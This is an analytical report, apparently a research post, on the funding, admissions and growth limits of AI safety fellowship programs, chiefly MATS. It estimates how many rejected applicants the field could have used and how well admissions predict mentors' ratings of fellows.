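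Applications for summer 2024 rose even faster than places. The larger awards came before applications closed, so funding rose before both applications and places did. The grants may have attracted applicants by paying for more mentors and a larger program, or the funder may have expected interest to grow.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists much larger sums for later years, with $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. About 96% of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The largest payment, $11,823,980 in July 2025, was almost exactly half of a $23.6 million grant to MATS reported for that May, so it may have been the first of two installments.

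The number of places has grown since then, but by less than funding. The 2025 cohorts had about 180 places. If the new autumn cohort has 100 fellows, the 2026 cohorts will have roughly 300, an increase of two-thirds, while cash donations more than tripled from 2024 to 2025. Some of the money is probably for later years, and each place also costs more. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, which together equal the total grant funding per participant in 2023. Each place also includes housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

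Training programs other than BlueDot also received large grants in 2025. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* includes $1.7 million for the PIBBSS summer fellowship, and Open Philanthropy lists $2.3 million for ERA's fellowships. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records about $1.04 million for ARENA, after an earlier grant in July 2024. ARENA's cohorts still hardly grew. The grants may have paid only for courses of the same size, or ARENA may have been short of teachers or classroom space.

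Funding seems likely to keep growing. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving's total AI safety giving will rise from about $400 million to $1 billion in 2026, and that giving by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy will rise from $60 million to $350 million.

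These are rough estimates, and Coefficient Giving is more cautious in its letter. It warns that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organizations takes a lot of its grantmakers' scarce time. A program could therefore wait for money even when the funder has plenty, because nobody has had time to assess it.

### Staff, offices and jobs

A larger program also needs more staff to run it. MATS has a few dozen full-time staff, according to Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive discloses that his wife is one of them. Kidd told Haimes that the field overlooks people he calls "amplifiers", who manage people and projects and know enough to follow the research. He knew of no clear route for training them, although programs now exist for people who want to found AI safety organizations. A shortage of such staff would limit the number of places even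 if programs had enough mentors and money.

Office space is easier to buy. In summer 2023, MATS had 50 in-person participants and ten remote ones. Kidd prefers to bring people to a few shared offices because he thinks they learn more there, and paying for desks elsewhere would cost too much. Funders also support shared offices directly. Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records about $1.65 million for a London center that supports AI safety programs. A program can offer remote places when its office is full, so desks were probably not the main limit at MATS.

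The number of jobs available afterwards may matter more than money or mentors. A program that could expand still has a reason to stay small if there are no jobs for the people it trains. Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area but very few of them got jobs. He thought they had come about two years too soon.

Prospects for MATS fellows have improved since then, and about 80% of them now work in AI safety or security. But *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships and found that over 10% went on to another fellowship. Some probably wanted more training, and others may not have found a job, but they all took places that could have gone to newcomers.

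The job market may also explain why Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety while he had a list of good mentors to spare. A fellowship mentor may give a few hours a week for three months, but an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years. Organizations with few senior staff therefore look for people who can already work alone. The field can have enough mentors for its fellowships but too few senior researchers to supervise all their graduates in jobs.

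### The argument for growing slowly

Some people in the field also thought programs should not grow as fast as they could. An influential 2022 memo argued against building AI safety into a mass movement. As Kidd summarized it for Haimes, the memo gave two reasons. First, less able newcomers would dilute the community and publish bad ideas, which the public might then take up. Second, the first research directions to attract many people would shape the field for a long time, so early mistakes would be hard to undo.

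Kidd took the second argument seriously. When MATS, which had about 30 places, received funding for 60, he worried that choosing mentors by his own taste could steer the field in the wrong direction, so he set up the panel of advisers. Concern about growth affected which mentors MATS accepted but didn't stop the program from expanding.

In his essay on founders in AI safety, Kidd rejects the argument that growth would dilute the field. He replies that introductory programs can attract weak candidates without harm if fellowships and funders keep high standards later on. Forums can moderate poor posts, and funders can slow growth if it goes wrong. He also argues that growth need not lower the field's average ability, because most capable people work outside it. Even if the average did fall, he expects that more researchers would achieve more in total.

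He also argues that funders held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately, while the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year. He accepts that restraint can be right in particular cases. He acknowledges that he has an interest in the question, because he heads an organization that funders might have held back.

The grants to MATS don't show whether he is right. Three cohorts of about 60 could mean that Open Philanthropy wanted MATS to stay small, or that it had many other requests to meet after FTX's collapse. Open Philanthropy gave MATS much more from late 2023, so any restraint didn't last. Records of how much MATS requested and received would be far better evidence.

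The case for limiting a program's growth depends on whether the additional fellows find supervised work. If they do, growth mainly costs money. Otherwise, a larger cohort mostly means that people compete for jobs instead of fellowship places. Kidd's recollection of 2022 supports some caution at that time, but the later employment record of MATS fellows makes the concern less persuasive for programs like MATS.

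### Applications and working researchers

Kidd's essay also gives growth rates for the number of people trying to enter the field and the number working in it. The last row of the table comes from Stephen McAleese, who in September 2025 estimated staff numbers at 70 technical AI safety organizations founded since 2000.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
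| Applications to mentor at MATS | 2.2 times | 10.6 times |
| Applications to be a fellow at MATS | 1.8 times | 5.8 times |
| Working AI safety researchers (Kidd) | 1.25 times | 2.0 times |
| Technical AI safety staff (McAleese) | 1.21 times | 1.8 times |

At these rates, fellowship applications per working researcher would triple in three years. Kidd concludes that training programs and founders of new organizations are what limit the field.

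The agreement between the last two rows is weaker support than it looks, because Kidd supplied some of McAleese's data. The application rates may also be out of date. Correcting for unfinished applications reduces the growth in MATS applications since summer 2024 to about 1.09 times a year, slower than the growth in researchers. The evidence for a gap is convincing for the period from 2023, but the gap may have stopped widening.

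McAleese's count of about 620 active technical staff almost certainly misses many people. It covers organizations known for AI safety, so it leaves out academics who do similar work but don't call it AI safety. It also lists only 40 people at Anthropic, which has hired at least 70 of its own fellows since early 2025, though not necessarily all for safety research. However, the count includes Apart Research twice, which inflates the total.

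A comparison with MATS points to the same undercount. Growth of 21% a year to 620 means a net gain of about 110 people in the latest year. The two MATS cohorts of 2025 had about 175 fellows, and if 80% of them stayed in the field, MATS alone would have added about 140 people. Some of them will have replaced people who left, gone into governance or returned to jobs they already had. The rest probably work at companies and universities that the count largely misses. If so, the number of researchers has been growing faster than in either estimate.

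## How many of the rejected applicants could the field have used?

MATS had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, leaving 2,077 people without one. That number greatly overstates how many more people the field could have used, because mentors would not have wanted every applicant. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguishes the "near misses", who would have got in if there had been more places, from people who need more training, people who may never suit the work and people who applied to the wrong kind of program. It puts people who can't get a visa or move at the right time in a separate group. More places would mainly help the near misses.

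An applicant who narrowly misses a place at one program may still enter the field through another. Subtracting places from applications at MATS would count the applicant yeedrag as unused talent, even though three other programs made them offers.

### The waiting list as a floor

The stages of the summer 2026 admissions process allow better estimates. The last column, calculated from MATS's counts, shows how many people would have been rejected for lack of places if everyone who reached that stage had been good enough.

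| Group assumed to be good enough | People | Without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2,203 | 2,077 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,865 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 678 |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by at least one stream | 519 | 393 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 63 |

The safest estimate is 63, the number of people on the MATS waiting list, because mentors had ranked them and MATS treats them as having met the mentors' standard. With room for all of them, MATS could have made 50% more offers.

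MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 of the 126 people offered places accepted (86%). At that rate, about 54 of the 63 people on the list would have accepted too. If MATS had filled the remaining 12 of its planned 120 places from the list, a little over 40 willing people would still have been left.

The true number is probably higher, because mentors had little reason to rank everyone they would have taken. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out that cohort size limits offers but not rankings, but a mentor with room for one or two fellows gains little by ranking a tenth candidate. About 100 mentors ranked 189 people, fewer than two per mentor, although some people were on several lists.

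The shortage of places was worst outside the main, experimental track, where a larger share of the people mentors wanted went without offers. Mentors ranked 147 people who had chosen the main track, and 107 of them (73%) received offers. They ranked 42 of the 520 people who had chosen only other tracks, such as theory or policy, and 19 of those 42 (45%) received offers.

### What a ceiling might look like

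A generous estimate is 393, the number of people whom mentors tested, interviewed or ranked but who received no offer. This is almost certainly too high, since mentors use tests to find out who isn't good enough. The largest stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, set a five-hour engineering task. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the six people who took it and received offers averaged 32 points, while the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test averaged 22. But at least one other stream ranked 29% of those 80, so rejection by one demanding stream doesn't mean a person was too weak for every stream.

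A ceiling also has to allow for good applicants whom mentors never saw. Between the first screen and the mentors' review, MATS cut 1,187 people, mostly on the basis of scores that a language model gave their applications. For the main track, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS counted only 60% of an applicant's research score if their experience was far from the streams they wanted. Someone with equal marks on all three parts would lose a fifth of their total, so the formula could easily have excluded a good researcher from another field.

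MATS advanced some people despite low scores, which gives a rough idea of how many good applicants the cut removed. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 118 people whom a language model had recommended to a particular stream (excluding Neel Nanda's, which has its own process). Mentors ranked 13 (11%) of them, compared with 19% of all main-track applicants at that stage. If mentors had ranked 11% of all 1,187 applicants who were cut, about 130 more people would have met the mentors' standard. The real number is probably lower because the model had picked out the 118 as promising.

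Adding the 130 to the 393 gives a rough ceiling of 520 people, four times the number of offers. The underlying records are inconsistent, however, and another MATS analysis counts 1,059 people at the mentors' stage instead of 804, which would reduce the 130 to about 100.

Two other comparisons in the same analysis are less useful than they look. Mentors ranked none of the 892 main-track applicants who stayed out, but they never saw those applicants. MATS also let in 14 people with coding-test scores in the top 10%. Mentors ranked five of them, and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. The low scorers are a poor benchmark because their average score was 0.06, far below the 1.78 average of the people MATS had cut, and it is unclear how they got through. Five out of 14 is a good result compared with the 19% of everyone at that stage whom mentors ranked, but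 the group is very small.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that almost nobody with a low score had a real chance with mentors, and recommends cutting the bottom 30% to 40% of applicants who reach them. Its own table contradicts that conclusion. The lowest-scoring 30% of main-track applicants at the mentors' stage included about 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked, so a 30% cut would have removed about a quarter of them. Many of the 32 had probably got in by one of the special routes, which suggests that other evidence picked up strengths that the score missed.

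The true number of near misses is probably much closer to 63 than to 520. Mentors don't always fill every place they could, as MATS found when it fell three short of its target in winter 2024–25.

### How well can MATS tell who will do well?

If admissions were very accurate, nearly all the rejected applicants would have done worse than those who got in. MATS can check this only for its own fellows, by comparing their applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in ratings the applications explained. 100% would mean that MATS could have predicted every rating exactly, and 0% that it could have done no better than guessing the average for everyone.

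| Cohort | Fellows compared | Variation explained | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% | About 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | About 23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 55 | 26% | About 12% |

The last column adjusts for the small number of fellows. MATS seems to have used five features of each application in the first cohort and nine in the others. With 57 fellows, five random numbers per fellow would explain about 9% of the variation on average, so the first cohort's 8% is no evidence that the applications predicted anything.

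These figures understate how well MATS can judge its whole applicant pool, because fellows are a narrow group who have already passed the same tests. Statisticians call this range restriction. If MATS had chosen fellows by a single score, and that score predicted performance equally well at every level, the correlation among all applicants would be

R = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where r is the correlation among fellows and u is how many times more widely the scores vary among applicants than among fellows. A correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variation. If scores vary twice as widely among applicants, the correlation in the whole pool would be 0.76, which explains 57%. Applications may therefore separate strong applicants from weak ones quite well while saying little about which of two good applicants is better.

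Suppose that the correlation between scores and later performance across all applicants is only 0.5. Of two people whose scores differ by half a standard deviation, the one with the lower score would do better about 42% of the time. With a difference of two standard deviations, this would fall to about 21%. MATS similarly says that it can hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that precise ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Many people on the waiting list would therefore probably have done about as well as those who received the last offers.

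The ratings are also an imperfect measure of talent. Mentors rate fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. According to MATS, a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation across the four ratings, probably because a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate everything higher. An application can't perfectly predict a mentor's general impression of a fellow.

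Who does the scoring may matter too. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compared human reviewers' scores with counts of the skills a language model found in the same applicants' résumés. For the two 2025 cohorts, the human scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings, while the counts explained 5% and 6%. The comparison leaves out the fuller scores MATS used in 2026, so it doesn't show that automated scoring made the summer 2026 decisions worse.

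### The coding test

CodeSignal, the coding test that MATS gave applicants, predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated the fellows. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found this in three consecutive cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The average across about 200 fellows is −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so any positive relationship among them is very weak.

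MATS may have rejected some applicants for weak coding skills that would have made little difference to their research. But the results don't show that coding ability is unimportant. Applicants with low scores probably had to be unusually good at something else to get in, while strong coders could get in with weaker research records. Once admitted, the two groups could perform equally well even if coding ability helps everyone. To find out whether the test screens out capable researchers, MATS would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores.

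### Rejected applicants who came back

Returning applicants provide the most direct evidence that earlier rounds turned away people who were good enough, or soon would be. According to MATS, mentors ranked 86 of the 567 returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of the 1,633 first-time applicants (6.2%) in summer 2026. Returning applicants therefore made up almost half of those ranked. A few returning applicants may have turned down an earlier offer, but MATS had presumably rejected most of them.

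MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages, where people who have seen the application form before may write better answers, but its figures suggest that the mentors' stage mattered at least as much. About 49% of returning applicants reached mentors on the main track, compared with 31% of first-timers, a factor of 1.6. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers, a factor of 1.8. By then the two groups had almost the same average application score, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors saw something in returning applicants that the score did not reflect.

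Some returning applicants had probably improved, and others may have been good enough all along. The people who reapply are also likely to be those who came close the first time. Without knowing how far they got last time, MATS can't tell which explanation applies. Whichever does, adding up the waiting lists of several cohorts would overstate the number of people the field missed, because someone on one list may be a fellow a year later.

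Luck and error also affect who gets rejected. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant with no machine learning experience on their résumé. Astra and OpenAI's own safety fellowship rejected them before OpenAI's safety team took them through MATS. yeedrag got into SPAR after first receiving an email rejecting them from every project. Both mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch. Kairos then corrected what seems to have been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, but the rejection would have stood if the mentors hadn't followed up.

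### Were the later cohorts weaker?

If MATS had been lowering its standards to fill larger cohorts, the applicants it rejected would be less of a loss to the field. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives fellows' average mentor rating and the share rated 8 or higher out of 10.

| Cohort | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
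| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings show no sign of decline over time. The summer cohorts, which seem to have been larger, scored about a quarter of a point lower than the winter ones. Larger cohorts may therefore be slightly weaker, but the evidence is limited because mentors and rating methods also changed from round to round. None of these cohorts had more than about 100 fellows, so the ratings can't show what would happen if MATS doubled in size.

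In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended against funding AI Safety Camp, replied that the typical participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the program, and that they might be better machine learning researchers than people in the early cohorts but were worse contributors to the field.

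Kidd disputed the claim about half of the participants. He pointed to the falling acceptance rate and said mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had "consistently increased". Habryka answered that a low acceptance rate was part of the problem, because a more prestigious program attracts more people who are good at seeming to fit. He suspected ratings had risen because more mentors were looking only for machine learning skill. Kidd largely accepted that explanation. He said more and more mentors cared mainly about the ability to carry out research, not knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he considered that a strength.

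Fellows could have become better at experiments, as Kidd said, even if fewer of them understood the case for worrying about AI, as Habryka said. In the same discussion, a former fellow who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 partly supported each of them. This person thought that quality had slipped slightly and fewer people stood out in 2025, but that the 2023 cohort had more very incompetent people. They added that some 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had applied to the early cohorts, leaving fewer for later ones.

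Figures MATS has since published weaken Kidd's evidence more than his conclusion. When he wrote, the three most recent average ratings were 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16, so they weren't rising consistently. Higher coding scores are also poor evidence of better fellows, because the scores helped decide who got in and didn't predict mentors' ratings.

They also give Habryka's concern some support. In all three cohorts with data, fellows with higher coding scores received lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. MATS could have produced this pattern by admitting some people for their coding and others for their commitment. The pattern doesn't show that commitment has fallen over time. MATS could test that by publishing each cohort's average ratings for commitment and AI safety knowledge, ideally from mentors who took part in several cohorts.

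The dispute also affects the count of near misses. The 63 people on the waiting list met the standards of the mentors MATS had chosen. A panel that cared most about strategy might not have wanted some of them, and might have preferred some of the people the engineering tests removed.

### What did rejected applicants do next?

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how many rejected applicants the field could have used. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programs and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Programs that discuss what would have happened without them rely on participants' own guesses. The paper estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programs. It also reports that Kairos raised $50 million based on a "shallow retrospective" covering about 80 people.

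The existing career data cover people who got in. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates that about 80% of former fellows still work in AI safety, but without the same figure for rejected applicants, we can't tell how much of this is due to the fellowships. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey and warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful people.

Reapplying is the best-documented path after a rejection, but most people MATS had rejected did not reapply for summer 2026. They may have found a job, joined another program, worked independently or lost interest, but nobody has published counts of each outcome. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* raises the concern that repeated rejection drives people out of the field, but gives no figures.

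When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research, who couldn't find better options. He thought working independently was worse for some of them than a place at MATS. As head of the program, he has an interest in its expansion, but he had also seen the applications.

Some programs already single out their strongest rejected applicants. Lateral Workshop sends them a different rejection letter, and SPAR has one for the top 10%. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions, including one for people on its waiting list. Horizon's career accelerator pays for its strongest rejected applicants to attend a workshop in Washington, DC. Publishing how many people receive each letter would take almost no effort and would give a rough count of the strong applicants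 rejected across the field.

In a follow-up study, MATS could compare the careers of the 63 people on its waiting list two years later with those of the 63 people who only just received offers. Since ranking near the cut-off is largely guesswork, the two groups should have been similar at the start, and later differences would mostly reflect the fellowship. If the waitlisted group did nearly as well, the field would have lost little by rejecting them. If they did much worse, they could have lacked a credential rather than ability, since 30 of the surveyed alumni said MATS had helped them by strengthening their résumé. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 20 percentage points in the share working in AI safety. MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect a smaller one.
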